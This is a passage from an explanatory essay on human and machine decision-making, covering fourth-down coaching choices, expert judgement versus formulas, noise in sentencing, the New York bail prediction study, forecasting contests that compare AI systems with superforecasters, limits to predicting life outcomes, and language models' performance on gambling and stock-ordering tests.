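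This suggests that much of the earlier caution was a mistake, and that it lasted for a decade after Romer published his calculations. But attempts also became more successful, rising from 46% in 2014 to 57% in 2024, which makes going for it a better choice than it used to be. Owners and fans may also have become more forgiving. If a coach in 2004 was more likely to lose his job over a failed gamble than over a cautious defeat, kicking could have been a good decision for him even if it was bad for the team.

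In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) assumed instead that coaches' decisions from 2014 to 2022 were as good as possible, and calculated what attitude to risk would make them so. They found that coaches were cautious, but tolerated more risk in the opponent's half of the field and in later seasons. Because this method assumes that coaches make no mistakes, it can't detect any, and it can't distinguish coaches who learned that going for it wins more games from coaches who came to enjoy risk.

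The models' advice is an imperfect benchmark. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, note that such models learn from only about 4,000 games, each with a single winner. They drew 101 random resamples of past games, fitted a model to each, and counted how many recommended the same choice. For one decision in 2023, a popular model strongly recommended going for it, but 44% of their models recommended a field goal. They could be confident about the best choice on only 48% of fourth downs from 2018 to 2022. Coaches also sometimes have better information than the models. Sandholtz and colleagues point out that the public data record both two inches and 71 inches as one yard to go, but a coach can see the difference.

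Even so, the bias toward kicking remained when Brill and colleagues looked only at the clear cases. Coaches chose correctly on 91% of the downs where they should have kicked and 49% of those where they should have gone for it. A coach who ignores the model's advice in a doubtful case may not be making a mistake, and counting such cases as errors would exaggerate the room for improvement.

### Experts against formulas

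Doctors, parole boards and admissions committees often have to predict how someone will turn out. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether they should combine the evidence in their heads or let a formula do it. He didn't dispute that experts were good at gathering the evidence, for example by noticing that a patient seems confused. He found about twenty studies that compared the two methods for predicting outcomes such as success in training and breaches of parole. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one.

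Meehl also described a case where an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. No formula can include every rare fact of this kind, so experts would seem to need the right to overrule formulas. But they may also see exceptions where there are none, and each time they overrule a formula that was right, they lose some of what they gained from the real exceptions.

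The evidence since then has mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and experts in 6–16%. In the rest, they were about equally accurate. The formulas' advantage was no smaller against more experienced experts, and it was larger when the experts had information from an interview. A more recent meta-analysis of 31 studies, *Are Risk Assessment Tools More Accurate Than Unstructured Judgments* (Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, 2025), found that scores from standard risk assessments also predicted violent, sexual or other offences more accurately than people's unaided judgement.

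These averages come from decisions that suit formulas, where people make the same kind of prediction many times and someone records the outcome. They are less informative about decisions like choosing a career or ending a war. The formulas' typical advantage is also modest, and in many of the studies a good clinician would have done at least as well without the formula.

The formulas don't have to be sophisticated, as Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A standard statistical formula gives each piece of evidence the weight that best fits past cases. Dawes put the evidence on a common scale and simply added it up, with equal weights. He also looked at formulas that imitated the human judges. Researchers had built these by finding the weights that best reproduced a judge's own predictions, without using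 any information about what really happened. These are some of the correlations with the actual outcomes:

| Prediction | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by other students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students, predicted by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Neurosis or psychosis, diagnosed by clinicians from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

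Equal weights work because the exact weights often matter little. Suppose two test scores have a correlation of 0.5. A total that counts the first score twice will have a correlation of 0.98 with a total that counts both once, so the two totals put applicants in nearly the same order. Weights estimated from a small sample can easily give worse results than equal weights, as with the investment methods that couldn't beat an equal division of money. People still have to choose which facts to include and know whether each is a good or a bad sign. Dawes thought experts did this well but were bad at combining the facts into a total.

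Decades ago, a clerk with pencil and paper could have made many routine predictions better than the experts did. Machines that no one would call intelligent can therefore achieve some of the possible improvement on human judgement.

### Why consistency helps

Dawes's most surprising result was that formulas imitating the judges predicted better than the judges did, even though the formulas used the judges' own ideas about what mattered. They did better because a formula gives the same answer every time it has the same evidence, whereas a person may be tired or still thinking about the last case.

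If a judge's ratings consist of a formula plus random variation, the judge's accuracy equals the formula's accuracy multiplied by the correlation between the judge and the formula. In the first row of the table, the students' accuracy was 0.33 and the accuracy of the formula that imitated them was 0.50, so a correlation of about 0.66 between their predictions and the formula's would explain the whole difference. Some of the variation may not be random, because a judge can notice a real pattern that a simple sum leaves out. In these results, though, the judges on average lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from such patterns.

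Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein called unwanted variation of this kind "noise" in their book of that name, *Noise* (2021). They distinguished it from bias, which is the average error. When the error is squared, the two add up:

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose valuers of a house worth £300,000 are £10,000 too high on average, and their valuations have a standard deviation of £20,000. In thousands of pounds, the average squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. A formula with the same bias and no noise would have an average squared error of 100, even though it would never once give the right price.

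Researchers can measure noise by giving the same case to several people and comparing their answers, even without knowing the right one. Kahneman and colleagues had underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same invented customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. The company wanted a single correct price, low enough to win the business and high enough to cover the risk, so when two underwriters differed that much, at least one was making an expensive mistake.

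The book applies the same idea to sentencing, where it is harder to defend. In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges gave sentences for 16 invented cases. The average prison term was 7 years, and the standard deviation across judges for a typical case was 3.4 years. If the sentences followed a bell curve, two judges picked at random would differ by about 3.8 years on average. About half of the variance arose because some judges were harsher in general, and the other half because judges disagreed about which cases deserved a longer sentence than they usually gave.

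Some of that disagreement might be about values. A judge who thinks prison should mainly deter others may be severe towards tax fraud, while one who thinks it should keep dangerous people off the streets may not. Kate Stith and José Cabranes had already criticised the pursuit of uniform sentences in *Fear of Judging* (1998), arguing that the federal sentencing guidelines prevented judges from properly considering the person in front of them. Their objection also applies to *Noise*. There may be no correct sentence to measure errors from, and squaring the error treats a year too many in prison the same as a year too few, which is a value judgement. Removing noise can also make things worse if every judge adopts the same mistaken rule, because no defendant then has a chance of escaping it.

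Defendants can still reasonably complain if their sentence depends on which judge was working that day. But their complaint is about unfairness between defendants, and it would be just as strong if each judge had perfectly applied a defensible theory of punishment.

Variation within the same person is better evidence of error. Kahneman and colleagues cite an experiment in which software developers estimated how long a task would take and later estimated it again. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average. A change in values doesn't explain the difference, because how long a task takes is a matter of fact.

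### The bail study

These difficulties all arise in research on bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues examined about 750,000 such decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Under New York law, the one risk judges were supposed to consider was that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict this from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, then tested it on cases they hadn't used to train it.

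Judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated as the highest risks, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if the program ranked all defendants by risk and the courts detained those at the top. If the courts detained as many people as before, missed court dates would fall by 24.7%. If they instead allowed as many missed court dates as before, they could detain 41.9% fewer people. For every 1,000 defendants, these figures work out roughly as follows:

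| | Detained | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 112 |
| Program, same number detained | 264 | 84 |
| Program, same number of missed court dates | 153 | 112 |

The study uses "crime" as shorthand for failing to appear, so citing it as evidence for a 24.7% cut in crime can be misleading. But in the same simulations, every category of crime the researchers examined also fell, including violent crime.

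#### Outcomes that nobody saw

Nobody knows whether the detained defendants would have returned to court. The swimming-pool survey had the same problem with residents who didn't answer, and here about a quarter of the outcomes are missing. The program learned only from people whom judges had released. Suppose two young men have identical records, but one has his family in the courtroom and the other tells the judge that he won't be coming back. The judge releases the first and detains the second. The program has no data on what happened in the courtroom, so it wrongly predicts that the second is as safe as the first.

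Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using differences between judges. Some judges were much more lenient than others, and defendants arrested in the same place at similar times were assigned to judges almost at random. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and ask which of them to detain as well.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those released miss court. A stricter judge with similar cases releases 80, and 15 of them miss court. The program then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 releases to detain. If six of those ten missed court, detaining them would leave 80 people released and 12 missed court dates, three fewer than under the stricter judge with the same number of people in jail. This comparison doesn't require guessing what detained defendants would have done, because the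 lenient judge actually released all 90.

Comparisons of this kind favoured the program. They rest on the assumption that lenient and strict judges are about equally good at noticing things that aren't in the records. They can show the effect of detaining more of the people whom lenient judges released, but not the effect of releasing people whom judges detained.

The figures of 24.7% and 41.9% require both. For detained defendants whom the program would release, the researchers filled in the outcomes of similar defendants who had gone free. They still found gains when they assumed that the detained were riskier than they looked. The evidence that the program can find high-risk defendants whom judges miss is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of either gain. The two figures also assume that courts would follow the program's ranking. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human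 Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that when judges can overrule an algorithm's advice, 90% of them do worse than the algorithm in the cases where they overrule it. Meehl's worry about broken legs seems to apply to most judges, though apparently not to all.

#### What the judges were trying to do

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to predict the judges' decisions, much as earlier researchers had built formulas to imitate clinicians. They concluded that judges "respond to 'noise' as if it were signal". When judges departed from their usual practice, perhaps because of how a defendant looked or behaved, this tended to make their predictions worse.

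But a judge may have other aims, such as preventing an attack on a witness even if that means more missed court dates. The researchers tested this by scoring the decisions on different outcomes, including arrests for violent crime, and the program still did better. Judges might also want to avoid jailing a higher proportion of black or Hispanic defendants. In simulations, the program could reduce racial disparities and missed court dates at the same time. These checks rule out the most obvious alternative aims, provided that judges pursued them one at a time. A judge who balanced several aims could still score worse on one and be content with the result.

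Other aims don't appear in the data at all. People can lose their jobs or homes when they are detained, and a judge might release a high-risk mother because nobody else can look after her children. Her release counts as a mistake in the score if she misses court, although the judge may have known the risk exactly. New York law didn't allow judges to act on this reason, but a judge who disobeyed the law wasn't necessarily bad at predicting.

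The result about noise doesn't settle the matter either. If judges depart from their usual practice out of mercy, the people they release will miss court more often than the judges' other decisions would suggest, and the departures will look like bad predictions. Researchers could ask judges to write down an estimate of each defendant's risk before deciding, which would separate the judgement of fact from the judgement of value. They could also give a judge the same file twice, several months apart. A judge who had a considered reason for mercy should usually make the same decision both times.

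## Forecasting contests and the limits of prediction

In forecasting contests, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A judge who wrote down each defendant's risk before ruling would be doing the same kind of forecasting. Scoring doesn't depend on what anyone wants to happen, so a contest tests judgements of fact separately from judgements of value. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, points out that every decision contains a forecast of this kind, even when nobody states it.

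### Scoring a forecast

The usual score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

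Suppose the chance of rain, given everything anyone could know, is 80%. Saying 70% then scores 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.17 on average. Saying 80% scores 0.16, and no other answer does better. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*,

expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Part of a forecast's score comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the rest comes from the forecaster's own error. Contest organisers see only the total, so a score of 0.17 could come from a small mistake about an uncertain event or a large mistake about a predictable one.

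A better score doesn't always lead to a better decision. In the medical example, the patient should accept the treatment that costs 10 whenever the probability of disease is above 0.1. Correcting a forecast from 0.3 to 0.2 doesn't change the patient's choice, but a smaller correction from 0.09 to 0.11 reverses it.

### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the 1980s. He had noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next, which made it hard to say what their expertise consisted of (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over about twenty years, 284 experts gave Tetlock more than 80,000 probability estimates. Many were for questions with three possible outcomes, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay much the same.

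Tetlock reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average the experts did no better than someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain didn't. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and changed their minds, while the worse ones tended to explain everything with one big theory.

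Some people were much better at forecasting than this. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament with about 500 questions on world events. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues won it with thousands of volunteers. Each year they put the most accurate 2% into teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of superforecasters kept their place the following year, whereas most would have dropped back if they had merely been lucky. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other volunteers were about events 100 days away. The researchers also randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions and found that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone, and that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

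The typical expert's forecasts left a good deal of room for improvement, and people achieved some of that improvement without machines. Crowds also forecast fairly well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions on four platforms, where the crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Matching is a modest achievement by itself, because a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days matches perfectly without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

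### Machines against superforecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with superforecasters. Epoch AI notes that a system can't have learned the answers in training, because the questions are about future events. A program generates half the questions, called "dataset" questions, from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half, called "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

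In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and filters out irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability. On market questions, the system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. FRI thought this more significant than success on dataset questions, where AI had caught up in May, because market questions often require judgement about events with no close precedent.

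"Indistinguishable" refers to p-values, which here give the chance of seeing the superforecasters ahead by at least the observed margin if the two sides were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually call a difference real only if the p-value is below 0.05. But a p-value of 0.14 is also quite likely if the system is slightly worse and the test is too small to show it. FRI said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

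Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team and sells superforecasts, replied within days with *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and haven't competed since. AI systems answer newer questions, and FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty but agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. This complaint is fair, given what the tournament found about teams, but limited, because the human benchmark is the median of 39 forecasts, which already cancels many individual mistakes.

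The company also thinks the questions suit machines. One market question asked whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and another whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good sports and climate data help a lot in answering both. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports the superforecasters' point that several AI systems take the test every two weeks, and with enough attempts one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

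### Copying the market

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. The superforecasters saw these prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. A system could therefore do well by repeating the price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a forecaster would score by copying the market price. The published scores use an index that gives 50 for always guessing 50% and 100 for perfect foresight, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains. FRI's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average these models' adjustments to the price made the forecasts less accurate.

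Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some entries will look good by chance. The superforecasters (p = 0.017) and Cassi's system (p = 0.004) came closest, and each would count as significantly better if it were the only entry tested. Dominus argues that testing these two separately is fair because other people had already singled them out. That holds for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but it is less convincing for Cassi's system, which FRI had singled out for scoring well, partly on the same questions.

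Dominus describes the 442 as doing worse than the price they were shown, but the scoring compares them with the price on the day forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one, so an entry that copied the older price exactly would count as worse than the market. The analysis is still good evidence that most systems add little or nothing to a market's forecast. It can't show that any particular system copies the price, since a good independent forecast would often be close to it too.

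Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions, where an AI system matched the market and by its own account relied heavily on market data. The company says superforecasters do better, and were 100% sure of a cut in September 2025 when the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. They were right, but one correct forecast is little evidence that they do better. If the market was at 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064 and theirs was zero. Their forecast was better only if the true chance of a cut was above 96%, which we can't tell from one outcome.

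### Fresh contests

FRI announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results do not appear to be out as of early December. The forecasting platform Metaculus already runs contests that avoid several of Good Judgment's objections. Ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, answer a random sample of the questions given to AI bots. The Pros can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which stay hidden from the bots. Metaculus picks the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on other questions, so a bot can't be selected because of luck on the questions shared with the Pros.

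For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the Pros'. A negative score means the Pros did better. For each average score, the table's last column gives the probability the bots would have assigned to the actual outcome if the Pros had assigned it 60%. The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

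| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant. For the spring season, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, or 57% to 61% in the table's terms. That is narrow enough to rule out a large difference between the teams on these questions. This is better evidence of parity than ForecastBench provides, although the questions all resolved within a few months. In the summer, four individual Pros still beat every individual bot.

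Matching human forecasters matters more when a machine does it than when another person does, because the machine is cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking one system how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Nobody can check these forecasts until 2040, but few people would have paid a human team thousands of dollars for a forecast on this question.

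### What would happen if

Most contest questions ask what will happen. Someone making a decision needs to know how likely each outcome is under each option, which is the p(*o* | *a*) in the formula for expected utility. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that FRI tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected AI systems to improve gradually at these questions as they get smarter. They wouldn't guess how the systems now compare with an average smart person, but thought they were still worse than the best superforecasters.

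Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Alexander imagines asking in 2025 whether the economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps them win and then persists, in which case voting for them does the economy no harm. A decision-maker needs to know the effect of the choice itself, and no contest can score that directly, because only one of the two futures happens. High scores on ordinary forecasting questions are therefore incomplete evidence that a system could advise a government well. FRI is trying a substitute for direct scoring with the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on.

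Forecasters also do badly on some kinds of events. Alexander notes that the best people and systems have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. A good forecaster should expect one in twenty events given a 5% chance to happen, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest a shared mistake.

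None of these contests shows how much better than both people and machines a forecaster could be. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would average the same score if every question had one answer with a 91% chance. A forecaster who made mistakes could also get that score on questions whose answers someone could have known for certain. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. Near-equal scores for people and machines fit their view, but a steadily improving machine would also produce such scores as it caught up with people.

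### Lives that nobody could predict

Researchers can look for a limit to how well an outcome can be predicted by giving many teams the same detailed data and seeing how well the best team does. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. The teams had thousands of facts about each of 4,242 families, gathered between the child's birth and age nine.

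The organisers scored entries by R², which is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

For a yes-or-no outcome, R² is the fraction by which a model's Brier score is lower than the score from always forecasting the base rate. About 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*. Forecasting 6% for every family gives a Brier score of about 0.056. Years of interviews and the work of 160 teams produced an R² of 0.05, which lowers that score to about 0.054.

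Because the six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as household income (0.53) and height (0.62), but the child's sex and height percentile at age nine predicted height about as well as the best complex model. Across all outcomes, the typical gain over a single-variable formula was only 0.01.

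These results come from half the sample, and Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, leaving out some newer models that might do better. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that did include newer models. In the contest, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18–45 would have a child within three years. Some used a detailed survey of about 1,400 people whose outcomes were known, and some used government records on about six million people.

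They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two percentages. The best survey model found 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of the people it picked had one. Its F1 score was therefore 2 × 0.66 × 0.91 ÷ (0.66 + 0.91) ≈ 0.76, out of a maximum of 1.

| | Survey | Government records |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, education and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Whether people said they intended to have a child | 0.64 | not recorded |
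| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

On the government records, a large language model and a transformer trained on life histories each scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. Adding records for more than about 100,000 people hardly helped. The scores in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model also did better when both models predicted the same people. One question about people's plans was more useful for prediction than decades of tax, work and housing records on a whole country.

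Newer models can help when they use information that older methods couldn't. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. A table of incomes and household sizes lacks the kind of information an essay contains, however well a model analyses it.

### Ignorance and chance

Sivak and colleagues estimated their ceiling by simulating people whose plans were fully known and never changed. Even a model with perfect information would score below 1, because some couples who try for a baby take years to conceive, some pregnancies miscarry and some contraception fails. The best survey model scored at least 0.10 below the ceiling. Better data or methods could close part of that gap, but the simulation leaves out other accidents, such as a couple splitting up or someone losing a job. Some of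 what the simulation treats as chance may also have causes that doctors could one day measure.

To look for the missing causes, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). An earlier version, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), distinguishes events that happen after the data end, facts that nobody recorded, and facts recorded too coarsely. For example, two nine-year-olds could have identical records even though one has an uncle who helps with homework, which no question covered. The records could also show that both families rent their homes, but not that one is behind on the rent. A longer questionnaire would reveal both differences, but not that one child's mother will be hit by a car four years later.

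Statisticians call all three kinds of error irreducible, meaning that no method can remove them with the data at hand, but the three have different implications for how far a machine could surpass people. When very different methods reach almost the same score on the same data, as they did with the Dutch records, more thought about those data probably won't help much. New information might help, and a machine that could interview every family would have an advantage over a person with a spreadsheet, but events like the car accident limit both equally.

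Weak predictions about individuals can still improve decisions about thousands of people, as they did in the bail simulations. A good decision-maker can also choose options that depend less on prediction. For example, a city that can't predict which families will face eviction can offer an emergency loan to any family that falls behind on rent.

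## Tests of AI systems as decision-makers

If intelligence is the ability to make good decisions, the most capable AI systems should decide well. Their forecasts are now about as accurate as those of skilled people, but a decision-maker also has to weigh possible losses against possible gains and, outside the laboratory, work out what the options are. Researchers have tested language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on gambles, stock orders and paid work. The models have done best where the right choice follows from a calculation.

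### Learning and betting

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues gave three psychological tests to five models and to 360 people at two Chinese universities. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

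In one test, players take a card from one of four decks in each of 80 rounds. Two decks pay more per card but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run, and players must learn this from their results. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did, and four came close to the results of standard algorithms for this kind of problem. In another test, players match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes without notice after eight correct matches in a row. Four models did better than the human participants, and DeepSeek-R1 did as well as they did.

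The models made different mistakes from people. In the matching test, all except DeepSeek-R1 erred mainly by applying an old rule after it had changed, whereas most human errors fitted no rule. Doing well on these tests also doesn't guarantee that a model can learn something complicated. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. As of July 2026, they showed little sign of improving with experience.

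In the remaining test, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes there are of each colour, picks a colour, and bets between 5% and 95% of their current score that the coin is in a box of that colour. All five models picked the more common colour almost every time. People did so less reliably when the split was close to even. People bet about a quarter of their score when the split was 6 to 4 and much more when it was 9 to 1, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the split.

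Li and colleagues call this failure to adjust a deficiency and note that in people it can be a sign of addiction or depression. Yet their own benchmark, which maximises the expected score, is to bet 95% every time, and by that standard it was the people who bet badly.

Suppose a player starts with 100 points and plays eight rounds, all with a 6-to-4 split. The median player wins five rounds and loses three.

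| Bet in each round | Average final score | Median final score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 402 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 148 | 129 |

A few enormous wins raise the average for large bets, but about nine in ten players who bet 95% finish with less than they started with. A player who would risk halving their score only if they had an equal chance of at least doubling it should bet 20% when the split is 6 to 4 and 80% when it is 9 to 1. People's bets followed that pattern. The difference between people and the two boldest models may therefore reflect different goals rather than different skill, as it may have for the judges in the bail study.

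Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and 360 Americans on choices between gambles, and measured how closely the choices followed expected payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are all "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. It was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. These models changed their choices when the researchers reordered the options or described gains as losses, and describing gains as losses affected them more than it affected people. The human correlation was 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff.

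Training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain most of the difference between the two kinds of model. For example, a mathematically trained version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B followed expected payoff much more closely than the ordinary version. Asking for a one-sentence explanation also helped most models, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid the benefit.

Choosing between two gambles by expected payoff is arithmetic, so it makes sense that mathematical training helps. The models did worse when they had to infer the probabilities from a list of past payoffs. GPT-5.1 lost little accuracy, but the conversational models lost a lot. People, by contrast, followed expected payoff more closely in this case. The experiment used variations on only three pairs of gambles, and the models never had to decide what information to collect.

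### Ordering stock

Shopkeepers often have to order goods before they know the demand. In the simplest version, called the newsvendor problem, unsold goods are worthless. One more unit is worth ordering if the chance of selling it is greater than its cost divided by its price. Suppose the price is 12 and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. If a unit costs 3, the shop should order 225, the point at which the chance of selling one more falls to 25%. If a unit costs 9, it should order only 75.

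*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA-8B on this problem over many rounds, and compared their orders with those of people in an experiment from 2000. The table shows each average order and the profit per round that a shop could expect if it always ordered that amount.

| | Order at cost 3 | Expected profit | Order at cost 9 | Expected profit |
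|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 979 | 175 | −84 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −61 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 897 | 158 | −22 |
| People | 177 | 970 | 134 | 46 |

People tend to order too close to the average demand, about 150 here, and the models did the same. This costs GPT-4 only about 4% of the possible profit on cheap goods. On expensive goods, all three models would lose money, while people would still make a profit.

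The models also reacted too strongly to recent demand. Demand in one round gives no information about the next, so there is no reason to change a good order. But after its largest misses, GPT-4o moved its next order towards the latest demand 83–100% of the time, compared with 17–38% for people. In one low-margin round it ordered 230 units instead of 75, and the reason it gave was to balance profit against risk.

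Liu and colleagues attribute these biases to the models' architecture, on the grounds that they persist even when the prompt includes the formula for the best order. Their results fit this explanation poorly for two of the three models. In one experiment they supplied the formula and raised demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that every possible order made a profit. GPT-4's average error with expensive goods fell from 100 units to 5, and GPT-4o's from 94 to 1. Only LLaMA-8B made large errors, missing the best order for cheap goods by 123 units. Most of the larger models' errors therefore came from not using the right method unless prompted to.

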